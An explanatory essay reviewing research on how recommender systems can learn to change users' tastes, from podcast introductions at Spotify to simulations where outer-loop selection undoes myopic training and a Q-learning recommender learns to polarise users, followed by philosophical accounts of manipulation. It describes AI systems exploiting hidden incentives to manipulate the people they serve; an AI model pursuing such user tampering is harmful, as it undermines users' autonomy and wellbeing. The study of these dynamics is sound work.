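The score combines return days with the chance that the user will try the show at all. Past behaviour predicts that chance less well when the show is unlike anything the user has played. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, measured the problem in the video feed of the Chinese shopping app Taobao. Click predictions were too high by 4.2% in categories that the feed had recently shown a user, and by 14.7% in categories that it had not shown the user for some time.

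Fan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of evidence about the user. When nothing links a user to a category, the model relies on the average behaviour of people who watch such videos, which is too optimistic for someone who has never chosen one.

An error of this size would not change the choice in the running example. If the predicted 0.08 chance of trying the history podcast is 14.7% too high, the true chance is 0.07, and the introduction with 100 further episodes is worth 0.49 clicks after displacement instead of 0.56, still well above the comedy show's 0.30. For a show near the break-even point, the same error could lead the app to make an introduction that loses clicks.

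Unreliable ordering would do more damage, because the app could introduce people to the wrong shows. Fan and colleagues argue that the predictions for unfamiliar categories are also poorly ordered, citing a typical error of 0.368, compared with 0.325 for familiar ones. But this error also depends on how often people click, so it doesn't measure ordering directly.

Their live experiment provides better evidence. Adding randomly chosen videos from unfamiliar categories to the pool of candidates did not significantly change how many new categories users encountered. Adding videos that the ranking model had scored highly in the past month but that were never shown raised the number by 3.47%, and people watched 2.62% more videos to the end. The model's scores evidently carried useful information about unfamiliar categories, even if they were too high on average. Fan and colleagues did not report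 whether the predictions for these high-scoring videos were accurate, and picking the highest scores also tends to pick the largest overestimates. The experiment also defined "new" loosely. A category counted as new if the feed had not shown it to the user for 15 days, even if the user already liked it.

The benefit went mostly to people the system already had a lot of data on. Among the most active users, the share of videos from unfamiliar categories rose by 8.9 percentage points, while among the least active it did not rise. Active users generate more ranking requests, so the system had accumulated more high-scoring videos it had never shown them.

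One response is to use information from outside the log. In *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Lu and colleagues at Google (2024) used a language model's general knowledge to find connections between interests that were missing from the platform's own records. The model proposed a new interest based on two of a user's recent ones. For example, it might propose sea life to a person who has been watching videos about buses and tropical fruit. The researchers sorted videos into 761 topics, trained the model on 7,610 successful moves between interests, and computed its proposal for every pair of topics in advance. In live tests, the system introduced users to more new interests, and people spent more time on the platform.

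Spotify has taken a similar approach to podcasts. In *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify*, D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to suggest episodes. The model receives the user's recent listening, a vector representing their long-term tastes, and an instruction to suggest either familiar or unfamiliar shows. Each episode has a short code derived from its title and description, so the model can suggest an episode that nobody has played yet.

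The extra information helped most with shows the user had never heard. Adding text to a version that used only the codes improved its ranking of unfamiliar episodes by 14.7%, and adding both text and the user's taste vector improved it by 35.4%. In a 21-day test on the home screen, D'Amico and colleagues found that plays of shows new to the user rose by 14.3%. The test counted plays, not how often people came back, so it is evidence of progress on predicting the first click but not on the other half of the score, which the stickiness model addresses.

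### What the engineers supplied

None of these systems shows that a general-purpose learner would discover the value of introductions without help. Spotify's engineers built in the assumptions that people form habits with individual shows and that recommending one show does not affect listening to another. A learner without these assumptions would have to learn from total listening, the measure that failed with 2.56 million users. Maystre and colleagues leave other researchers the challenge of developing algorithms that can find this kind of structure by themselves.

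The most useful assumption is that a recommendation should be credited only with later use of the same item. Counting only the minutes spent with the recommended show gave a far more precise result than counting all podcast minutes, even before the engineers added the records of earlier listeners. This assumption is fairly obvious, and engineers can adopt it without intending to change what people want. The argument for easy learning is strong for recommenders that are given a reward based on this assumption, but unproven for those that have to find one themselves.

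The same assumption limits what Spotify's system can learn. The history podcast's score does not rise if its listeners go on to other history shows. Likewise, a political show's score does not rise for making people want more politics, unless they return to that show for it. The system may still cause such changes, but this part of its training does not reward them.

A company could choose a broader measure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one political show leads to 10 more minutes of political listening of all kinds than another, with a standard deviation of 300 minutes. Detecting this would take 14,400 users per group, many more than 45 but well within the reach of a large platform. Recommenders trained in simulation have learned to shift users' wider interests, so learning these broader effects is harder but not impossible. How hard it is depends on how strong and concentrated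 the change is, and on whether anyone measures it at the right level.

Companies also learn by comparing whole recommenders, which avoids having to credit individual recommendations. In its nine-week test, Spotify changed the ranking of one shelf and detected a 1.7% rise in all podcast listening. A service with hundreds of millions of users can't practically run a test with 16 million users per group for each of 10,000 shows, but it can run one to compare two versions of its recommender. If one version made people slightly angrier about politics and they listened more as a result, the company could observe the increase and adopt that version without finding out why listening rose.

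## Which training methods learn to change their users

A company that keeps whichever version of its recommender produces the most listening is, in a loose sense, training the recommender, even if engineers trained each version only to predict the next click. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how this second layer of selection can change what a learner does. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in an algorithm's incoming data that its own behaviour causes. A recommender can cause this shift in two ways. The same people may come to click on different things, as our listener did after discovering the history podcast. Or different people may use the service, for example because a news feed has driven away its moderate readers, which changes the click log without changing anyone's preferences.

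### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's measured performance. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner performs the behaviour. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it is present but not revealed.

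Suppose a company judges its audio app by total clicks over two months, and introducing people to long podcasts raises that total. This creates an incentive to make such introductions. Myopic training, which rewards only immediate clicks, should hide that incentive from the recommender, while long-horizon training reveals it. Even then, the recommender might fail to pursue it if there are few records of return visits to learn from.

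Users' preferences can still change incidentally when the incentive to change them is hidden from the learner. Hiding it also doesn't give the learner an incentive to keep preferences fixed. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this approach, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

### Two tests of a supposedly myopic learner

They built two tiny environments in which a learner can do better later by doing worse now. In the first, which tests supervised learning, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step:

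$$y_1\sim\mathcal N(0,\,s\sigma^2),\qquad y_2\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

The state *s* is 0 or 1, and the penalty is the squared error. The best predictions for the present step are $\hat y_1=\hat y_2=0$. But if the learner predicts $\hat y_2>0.5$, the next state is 0, where $y_1$ is always 0 and therefore easy to predict. Predicting $\hat y_2$ just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes σ² from the error at the next step. This prediction reduces the long-run error if σ² is above 0.25, but a myopic learner should never make it.

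The second environment tests reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives rewards. Here, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but reduces the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The experimenters set the discount factor to 0, so the agent is supposed to defect. Cooperation counts as failing the test because it means the agent has learned from a later benefit that the training was meant to hide.

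Standard learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's own training, the inner loop, stayed myopic. The learners often failed when the population was large and replacement was frequent.

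### Why selection can undo myopia

Suppose one of two agents in the prisoner's dilemma happens to cooperate most of the time. The inner loop pushes both towards defecting. But the cooperator has been scoring about 0 per step and the defector about −0.5, so an outer loop that compares their scores copies the cooperator. It needs no information about why the cooperator scored better. A large population is more likely to contain such an agent by chance, and frequent selection gives the outer loop more opportunities to copy it before the inner loop trains it to defect.

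Selecting over longer intervals is only part of the explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every step. Krueger and colleagues think the outer loop also exploited a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated one step ago too, so it now receives the reward for that earlier action. They tested the two explanations separately. An outer loop that added up rewards over an interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. A myopic learner with no outer loop cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a particular starting condition. That learner mostly repeated its last action, so its estimate of the reward for cooperating came largely from steps that followed cooperation.

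Setting the discount factor to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. A click model with no record of what the app had shown a user before could make a similar mistake, crediting today's recommendation of a show with clicks that come from a habit last month's recommendations created.

The researchers also tested a remedy, context swapping, which rotates the agents through separate copies of the environment. An agent that cooperates moves on before its reward arrives, and the next agent collects it. Cooperation then raises a rival's score, so the outer loop should not favour it. In both tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of only ten agents with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

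### The simulated news site

The third experiment models a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender puts one type of article at the top. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict which article the user will choose. The simulation is built so that the top article affects that type of user in two ways. They become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interests them. Their interest in that type of article also rises by a fixed amount, and the simulation then rescales their interests so that their interest in the other types of article falls.

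Users would therefore change under any recommender, so Krueger and colleagues tested whether an outer loop makes them change faster or further. They trained 20 learners at a time, with the outer loop selecting for accuracy every ten steps, and compared 20 trials with matching ones that had no selection. Selection made accuracy rise faster. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

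Among learners with the same accuracy, selection was associated with larger shifts in users' interests when they predicted more than 60% of choices correctly, and with smaller shifts below that level. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. A plausible reason is that early differences in accuracy mostly reflect how well each learner has learned its users' existing interests. Once most learners have done that, the one selected is more often the one whose users have become easiest to predict. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because changing users' interests can itself raise accuracy. The 60% figure also comes from this simulation and may not apply to a real service.

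Context swapping didn't work on the news site. In the two small tests, every copy of the environment called for the same behaviour, so a learner could move between copies without relearning anything. The copies of the news site started with identical users, but the users diverged as each recommender shaped its own audience. A learner that moved to another copy met users whose interests it had not learned. Swapping slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and made no noticeable difference to the shift in users when there was one. Krueger and colleagues believe that the divergence between copies makes the method unsuitable for content recommendation.

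The simulation represents each type of user's interest in each type of article by a single number. The researchers had in mind people's tendency to believe a claim more readily when they have seen it before, but a rise in that number could also stand for learning that such articles exist or coming to like them. The model has no back catalogues, and its rescaling rules out the main effect of the history podcast, which gave the listener more to want without necessarily making them want comedy less.

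### What a long A/B test selects for

An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of a recommender and compares the results. If a company measures engagement over 60 days and keeps the winner, the test acts as an outer loop, however the versions were trained. Users normally stay with one version throughout, so each version benefits from the habits and tastes it has created. Context swapping does the reverse. A version that happened to introduce more people to long podcasts could win for that reason, as could the version in the earlier example that made people angrier about politics.

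Such selection is much weaker than population-based training, which can copy the best learners every few steps. A company that compares two versions over two months makes only one choice in that time. But the choices accumulate over years of product launches, and companies have begun to automate the search for new versions to test. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes a system at YouTube in which language-model agents propose changes to the model that ranks videos. A fast loop screens the proposals offline, and a slow loop runs live A/B tests on those that pass. On the YouTube-wide metric, the agents' improvements outperformed 64% of the launches that engineers had produced manually in the previous six months. *RecHarness* (2026) describes the slow loop's measures as delayed business metrics and lists several similar systems from the same year.

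Such gains could come from better predictions, introductions, or changes in taste, and an engagement metric doesn't distinguish between them. The model that YouTube's agents modify also uses reinforcement learning, so it may reward later effects, as the outer loop does.

A company could hide the incentive to change users by reassigning them to a different version every day. Each version's lasting effects on users would then be spread across the versions' results, so the test would mostly measure immediate responses. But it would also miss the value of a good introduction to unfamiliar content. Alternatively, the company could end a long test as Freitas-Groff proposed, by moving everyone to the same recommender and giving comparable users the same starting profile. Any remaining difference would probably be in the users themselves.

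### A recommender that learns to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, used long-horizon training without an outer loop. They call user tampering "learnable" if a recommender can raise its expected reward by influencing the user's hidden preferences. They say a recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations didn't affect preferences.

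This definition also covers harmless cases, because the paper uses "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. If the audio app would have shown comedy but instead shows the history podcast because of the later episodes the listener will want, it is exploiting user tampering by this definition.

Their simulation models political polarisation rather than an introduction to unfamiliar content. A recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a probability of clicking on each source. For example, a strongly left-wing user has a probability of 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the other two. The researchers assumed that showing left-wing users right-wing content makes them more likely to click on left-wing content later, and the reverse for right-wing users. They based this on studies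 in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. They capped the click probabilities at 0.75.

The recommender learned to exploit this through Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed content from the other side, which the user seldom clicked. For the rest of the session, it showed content from the user's own side. It used the same strategy on users who were not in its training, but not on centrists, because the researchers had fixed centrists' preferences.

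A rough calculation shows how this can increase clicks. The strongly left-wing user would click on 12 of 30 recommendations if shown only left-wing articles. If each right-wing article multiplied the chance of a later left-wing click by 1.1 (an invented figure), seven of them would raise that chance to its cap. The recommender would then get about 0.7 clicks from those seven and 17.3 from the remaining 23 left-wing articles, for a total of 18.

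The simulation therefore shows that a learner can find such a strategy by itself when one exists, but it is not evidence that one exists on a real news site. The result depends heavily on the assumption that polarised users click more, as does Russell's claim about extreme users. The learner also had unlimited simulated practice with three sources, whereas Spotify's system could estimate the value of an introduction from records of a few thousand listeners per show.

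Even in the simulation, the gain was modest. A crude strategy that recommended at random for the first ten steps, then stuck with the source that had the most clicks per recommendation, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that safer strategies can do about as well, yet repeated training kept leading to the polarising one. But about three of the ten random recommendations would have come from the opposing side, so the crude strategy polarised its users too, which may explain some of its success.

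A follow-up, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), made different assumptions and got a different result. Sparr placed users on a scale from far left to far right. He assumed that content close to a user's position pulls them toward it, that distant content pushes them away, and that users are most likely to click on content close to their own views. A deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate long-run values, changed beliefs only a little on average when Sparr rewarded it for all clicks. When he rewarded it only for clicks on extreme content, it drove users to the two ends of the scale, although about half of the centrists left the platform.

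Sparr says the click-trained agent in the first result had no incentive to shift beliefs, though it is more precise to say it had little to gain. The seven categories of content covered the whole scale, so the agent could usually find something close to a user's present views. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, by contrast, polarised users clicked more. Together, the two studies suggest that long-horizon training changes users when some kinds of user click more than others and the recommender can turn people into those kinds. Our podcast listener became such a user after the introduction, with several hundred more episodes to click on.

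### Existing tastes that grow stronger

Amplification can happen without a long horizon or an outer loop. In Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a recommender gives each item a score *s* based on the match between the item and its estimate of the user's tastes. It turns the score into a predicted probability σ(*s*) that the user will like the item, and shows high-scoring items more often. The researchers assume that the true probability π differs from the prediction:

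$$\pi-\sigma(s)=\gamma\,\alpha\,r(s),\qquad r(s)\approx 2.33\,s\,e^{-s^2}$$

Here γ is the user's sensitivity to influence, and α keeps the probability between 0 and 1. For an item with a score of 0.5 and a user with γ = 0.5, the recommender predicts a 62% chance that the user will like the item, but the true chance is 79%. For items with negative scores, the true chance is lower than predicted.

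Kalimeris and colleagues assume that when the recommender corrects its estimate, the user's true liking moves beyond the new prediction as well. They prove that this process has no stable equilibrium if the catalogue is varied enough. The only possible equilibrium is a user with no preferences at all, and any initial preference grows stronger at every step. In simulations that took initial tastes from film and song ratings, predicted probabilities moved towards 0 or 1, and recommendations concentrated on items that the system had initially predicted the user would like.

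The learner only fitted its predictions to responses. The assumption about users produced the growth in preferences, and real people's ratings supplied only the starting points. The change is best described as taste formation, since the users' liking intensifies and they already know about every item.

One of the simulations comes closer to introducing users to unfamiliar content. A rare kind of content made up between 0.1% and 1% of the catalogue, and the researchers gave users tastes that matched it. The recommender became increasingly likely to show this content, however rare it was. More ordinary items that suited the users served as a "bridge" by helping the system learn what they liked. The researchers were thinking of mildly objectionable content leading to worse content, but a popular history programme might lead an app to recommend an obscure medieval series in the same way.

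They also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook with users whose video recommendations had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity over a week. They cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for 37,000 of these users and left them unchanged for a control group of the same size. The treated group saw fewer of these videos and interacted with content up to 2% more, so the recommender had apparently been showing more of them than was good for engagement. They did not measure whether anyone's tastes had changed, and the system's predictions of what these users wanted may simply have been wrong.

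### When almost any recommendation will do

In Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, each recommendation moves a user's tastes towards an item they like and away from one they dislike. As in Curmei and colleagues' models, the user's rating is the match between two lists of numbers, here $p_t$ for tastes and $q_t$ for the item. It runs from −1 to 1. After each item, tastes change by

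$$p_{t+1}\propto p_t+\eta\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t$$

The symbol ∝ means that the model rescales the result to length 1, and η sets how easily the user changes. Suppose η is 0.1 and a user's initial rating of an item is a lukewarm 0.1. If the recommender shows that item 32 times in a row, the rating rises to 0.9. If the initial rating were −0.1, it would fall to −0.9.

To get high ratings in the long run, the recommender therefore needs only to find an item the user likes slightly and keep showing it. In the example, the total shortfall from a perfect rating of 1 each time never exceeds about 18 points, even over thousands of recommendations. Dean and Morgenstern also give a simple way to find such an item. The recommender picks one of two contrasting items, shows it repeatedly and adds up the ratings, then switches to the other if the total is negative. With noisy ratings, the number of trial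 showings needed is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\log T}{a^2}$$

where σ is the size of the noise, *T* is the total number of recommendations, and *a* is the smallest of the initial matches involved, ignoring signs. With σ = 0.5, *a* = 0.3 and *T* = 1,000, about 19 showings are enough. In a poster on the work, Dean and Morgenstern conclude that, if the catalogue contains opposites, "very little needs to be known about users or items".

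If exposure reliably strengthens mild liking, a recommender can benefit from changing people's tastes without a detailed model of the user. This counts against Freitas-Groff's view that an algorithm would find it hard to learn to change tastes. But this account of exposure leaves out boredom, and few people would love a podcast episode after hearing it 32 times.

The result is also weaker evidence about what training rewards than it first appears. A recommender that began with an item the user rated 0.8 would lose only about 1.3 points in total, so myopically picking the best match already works very well. In this model, changing the user's tastes can improve the results of a poor recommender, but long-horizon training could add little to a good one by steering the user elsewhere.

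A recommender needs to know much more about users to leave their tastes alone than to get high ratings. Always showing the closest match still moves a user's tastes towards that item, and people with different starting tastes can end up alike if they share a closest item. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. They prove that a suitable random mixture of items can keep tastes nearly unchanged, provided that the user's tastes become harder to change over time and the catalogue contains items on the right sides of the user's starting point. To choose this mixture, the recommender must know that starting point quite precisely, whereas getting high ratings only required knowing which of two items the user liked.

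Like Curmei and colleagues' models, this one describes how tastes form but leaves out awareness, so it cannot represent a first encounter with the history podcast.

### Users modelled from real data

Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender also learned to shift its users under long-horizon training. In all of these simulations, the researchers wrote the rule for how users change. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) instead tested recommenders on simulated users whose clicks were predicted by a neural network trained on logs from a NetEase game. They first recorded how likely each simulated user was to click on each item by itself. After several rounds of recommendations, they measured how much the ranking of the user's favourites had changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different favourites).

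| Recommender | Click rate | Share of clicks on initial favourites | Change in favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by initial preferences | 0.44 | nearly 100% | 0.65 |
| Click models that ignore recent clicks | 0.45–0.46 | 69–70% | 0.76 |
| Click models that use recent clicks | 0.48–0.49 | 61–67% | 0.76–0.77 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.55 | 57% | 0.77 |

The recommender trained by reinforcement learning got the most clicks and changed users' favourites the most. But favourites changed by 0.65 even when the recommender followed users' initial preferences, so most of the change didn't depend on training for clicks. The differences among the trained recommenders were small, and one that reacted to each new click changed users barely more than one that ignored new clicks.

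The click models in the table had learned from the reinforcement learner's logs. When most of the logs came instead from the recommender that followed initial preferences, the models that used recent clicks changed users less than the models that ignored recent clicks. A myopic model can therefore learn some of a long-horizon system's behaviour by training on its logs, even without an outer loop.

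A second test, with users whose behaviour the researchers specified, shows this more clearly. These users had limited time, and high-quality items used up less of it. A planning recommender led them towards topics with better items. It got fewer clicks than its rival in the first nine rounds and more from the tenth on. Zhu and colleagues then trained a network to predict clicks, using equal amounts of data from the planner and from a recommender that followed initial tastes. The network, which took users' recent clicks into account, had an overall click rate of 0.383, close to the planner's 0.386 and well above the other recommender's 0.363.

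Both tests measure only clicks, so they can't show whether users who end up clicking on fewer of their initial favourites have changed their tastes or just discovered something they like better. The results from the network trained on game logs also depend on it responding realistically to sequences of recommendations that differ from those in the logs, which accurate click prediction on past data doesn't guarantee.

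More recent work uses language models as simulated users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each user has a fixed profile based on a real person's history and a second profile that changes with the recommendations they receive. The researchers rely on the language model to change tastes realistically, instead of writing a mathematical rule for how they change. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) describes earlier attempts to simulate filter bubbles with language models as "still limited in depth".

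*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) identifies a more specific fault. Simulators often give each user an activity trait that is supposed to affect only how long they browse, but it also affects the preferences they express, which distorts measures of their satisfaction. A simulated listener might therefore seem to have developed a taste for history because the researcher made them a heavy user. If researchers can correct this fault, language models have an advantage for studying introductions, because a researcher can specify which shows a simulated listener has never heard of. That would make it easier to separate awareness change from the other two kinds.

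## How an introduction differs from manipulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering covers both a news site that polarises its readers and an app that introduces someone to a history podcast to get clicks later. Most people would call only the news site manipulative. Explaining why is harder because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, so a recommendation can be manipulative under one definition but not another.

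### Four recommendations with the same first click

Suppose the audio app could put any of four unfamiliar items in the banner, and the listener would click on each with probability 0.08. The first is the history podcast, which the listener would have searched for if they had known it existed. The second is a chat show they would find pleasant enough, which the app favours over equally appealing shows only because it has 900 episodes. The third is a thriller serial in which every episode ends on a cliffhanger. People stay up late to finish it and then wish they had never started. The fourth is a political channel, which the app favours because its followers' clicks become more predictable.

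A first click on any of these looks the same in the log, and none of them would beat the comedy show's 0.30 without later clicks. But the history podcast's description is about what the listener would have done, the thriller's is about how people feel afterwards, and the other two give the app's reason for its choice. One item can fit two descriptions. For example, in the earlier calculation, the app introduced the history podcast because it had many episodes, and the listener would have wanted it anyway.

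### What philosophers mean by manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts most definitions into three groups. Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that worked, but hardly any influence is that extreme, so others count hidden influence more generally. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum consider an influence hidden if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so. Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators exploit people's reasoning rather than bypass it, so that people fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason.

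Another group of definitions treats manipulation as trickery, with deception as a special case. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet (a belief should be true, and an emotion should fit the situation) and that manipulators try to make people fall short of them, as Iago does to Othello. But people commonly call nagging manipulative, and it isn't a trick, so a third group of definitions appeals to pressure that stops short of coercion. In an early example, a patient takes a drug because refusing would upset the doctor. Noggle's more recent Mistake Account tries to cover both trickery and pressure as ways of leading someone into a mistake. A trick leads them into a faulty state of mind, and pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement.

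The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), instead defines manipulation as trying to make people do, think or feel something without caring whether the method used reveals any reasons to them. He called such influence careless, and *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls it negligent. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he changed the word to "indifferent", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. He borrows an example from Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because that is the most effective way to win the election. Klenk thinks this politician is still manipulating them.

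None of these philosophers discusses the four recommendations above, so the verdicts in the table are applications of their definitions.

| Manipulation as | History podcast | Chat show | Thriller serial | Political channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Only if a hidden reason for the choice is enough | Only if a hidden reason for the choice is enough | No, because people can see the cliffhangers | Yes, if followers don't notice how it changes them |
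| Trickery | No | Only if the banner misleads | Doubtful | Yes, if it spreads falsehoods or misplaced anger |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes, if stopping is hard enough | Not by itself |
| Inducing a mistake | No | Only if the banner misleads | Yes | Yes, if it spreads falsehoods or misplaced anger |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if the app chose it for clicks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Where the definitions disagree

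The history podcast looks harmless under every definition except Klenk's, under which the verdict depends on why the app showed it. Klenk applies his view to YouTube's "watch next" recommendations. He counts them as manipulative if the system's function is to keep people watching and revealing reasons to them plays no part in how it chooses videos, even if nobody at YouTube intends to manipulate anyone. A banner trained on clicks fits this description even when it tells the listener something true and welcome. The app is then like Gorin's politician, who gives good reasons because they work.

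Klenk suggests testing for manipulation by asking whether the designers of the meditation app Headspace would have chosen its reminders even if the reminders had not revealed any reasons to be mindful. If so, the reminders are manipulative. (In the printed passage, they are manipulative if the answer is no, but this seems to be a slip because it contradicts his definition.) The audio app would have shown the history podcast whatever made people click, as long as it got as many clicks, so showing it was manipulative by this test.

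Klenk accepts that his definition is broad and covers much ordinary selling, but replies that manipulation in his sense is not always wrong. This makes the definition consistent, but we then can't use it to explain what is worse about the political channel than about the history podcast. It does explain why a friend's recommendation can deserve more trust than the app's, even when both recommend the same show. The friend would stop recommending the show if they learned that the listener had no reason to hear it, whereas the app would stop only if the clicks stopped.

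Whether the app manipulates listeners by promoting the chat show depends largely on what has to be hidden for an influence to count as manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that the hidden part might be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the way the influence came about. The listener can see the banner but not the app's reason for filling it with a show of 900 episodes. If hiding that reason is enough, nearly every recommendation is manipulative. Alan Strudler's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is narrower. It covers influence that works only because the person is unaware of the chain of events behind it, so one test is whether the recommendation would still work if the app disclosed its reason. "We chose this because there is plenty of it" would put off few people, but "We chose this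 because its followers become easier to predict" would put off many more.

In *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems*, Mondragón Briseño (2024) simulated how disclosure affects users of a book recommender. Simulated preferences changed by 9.79% when the system covertly gave priority to certain books, by 4.01% when users knew about the priority, and by 2.58% when no books had priority. These figures follow from assumptions about how readers respond to disclosure, so they don't show that real readers would respond this way.

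The banner for the chat show could also mislead without saying anything false. If it reads "Picked for you", the listener may assume that the app judged this show the best match for their tastes, when it only used the show's length to break a tie. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) adds that people draw conclusions about themselves from what they are recommended, and that these conclusions can be wrong if the reasons for the recommendations are unclear. A listener might decide, for example, that they are the sort of person who likes celebrity gossip.

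The thriller serial is the best evidence that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, since everyone knows what a cliffhanger is for. Klenk gives a similar counterexample, in which someone understands an influence and is still affected by it. Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they are appearing and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

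Brown's account of authenticity helps explain what is wrong with the thriller. It uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the desires people have and those they want to have. The listener wants the next episode but, on reflection, doesn't want to want it. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate such second-order desires because they rely on behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people want to want. The same argument partly supports introductions. In one of Brown's examples, a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents does not realise that she wants to paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. A good introduction might prompt a similar discovery, which would not appear in any record of her past choices.

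In the thriller and political cases, the app influences the listener, and so do the writers and presenters, but they may not all be manipulators. The writers put in the cliffhangers and the presenters make the political claims, while the app only directs people to them. That is a weak defence of the app if it chose the items for their effect on listeners, but a stronger one if it chose them for another reason and the effect was incidental.

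Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, doubts that manipulation can be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions. He thinks an influence is more manipulative the more typical features of manipulation it has, such as exploiting a psychological weakness or having effects the person doesn't want. By this standard, the history podcast is a very weak case of manipulation and the political channel is a fairly strong one. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, it is more useful to identify the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask what is wrong with it. That seems the better approach to recommenders, because the thriller and the political channel are objectionable for different reasons.

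### Four features proposed for AI systems

Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger partly follow this approach. They consider systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it, and describe possible definitions of manipulation using four features: incentive, intent, harm and covertness. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. Covertness is how unaware the person is of the way the system is trying to change them.

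Long-horizon training gives a recommender the same incentive to show the history podcast as the political channel if both lead to equally many later clicks. Carroll and colleagues say that an incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation.

They also discuss a proposal to count all intentional influence as manipulative, and point out that this would include a lot of acceptable influence. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what its pupils believe. A user might also ask a recommender to get them interested in mathematics. Our listener never asked the app to interest them in history, but might have readily agreed if it had offered.

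They argue that manipulation probably has to be covert, because people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. The thriller fits neither description well. Its listeners know about the cliffhangers and, on reflection, don't assent to their effect. But the definition of coercion cited in the same paper is reducing someone's acceptable choices to one, and these listeners could stop and go to bed. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness more cautiously, as a good proxy for manipulation but one that sometimes backfires.

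Harm separates the cases better. Carroll and colleagues review one definition under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off overall without it. The thriller's listeners, who lost sleep for something they regret, seem to meet this condition, and the history podcast's listener doesn't. People will disagree about whether the political channel's followers are worse off, partly because they disagree about politics. The comparison also requires a view of what the person would have been like otherwise.

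One example suggests that the length of a series can itself do harm. A recommender might lead people into a long video series because viewers who have spent many hours on it feel obliged to finish, even after losing interest. A chat show with 900 independent episodes creates little such obligation, but a serial of that length could create a great deal. The click log would look much the same for a devoted fan as for someone who felt trapped. An app could get some idea of who felt trapped by offering a short summary of the remaining episodes. Trapped viewers should be relieved to take it and stop, while fans would probably want to watch the episodes anyway.

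### What intent could mean for a trained model

Saying that the app deliberately changed the listener could mean several things. Engineers may have wanted the change. Spotify's engineers certainly wanted people to form lasting habits with podcasts, and they included the expected number of return days in the score. The system may compare the later consequences of different recommendations, as a planning recommender does. Or training may have favoured a model because of how it changed people, even though nothing in the model represents that change and no engineer asked for it.

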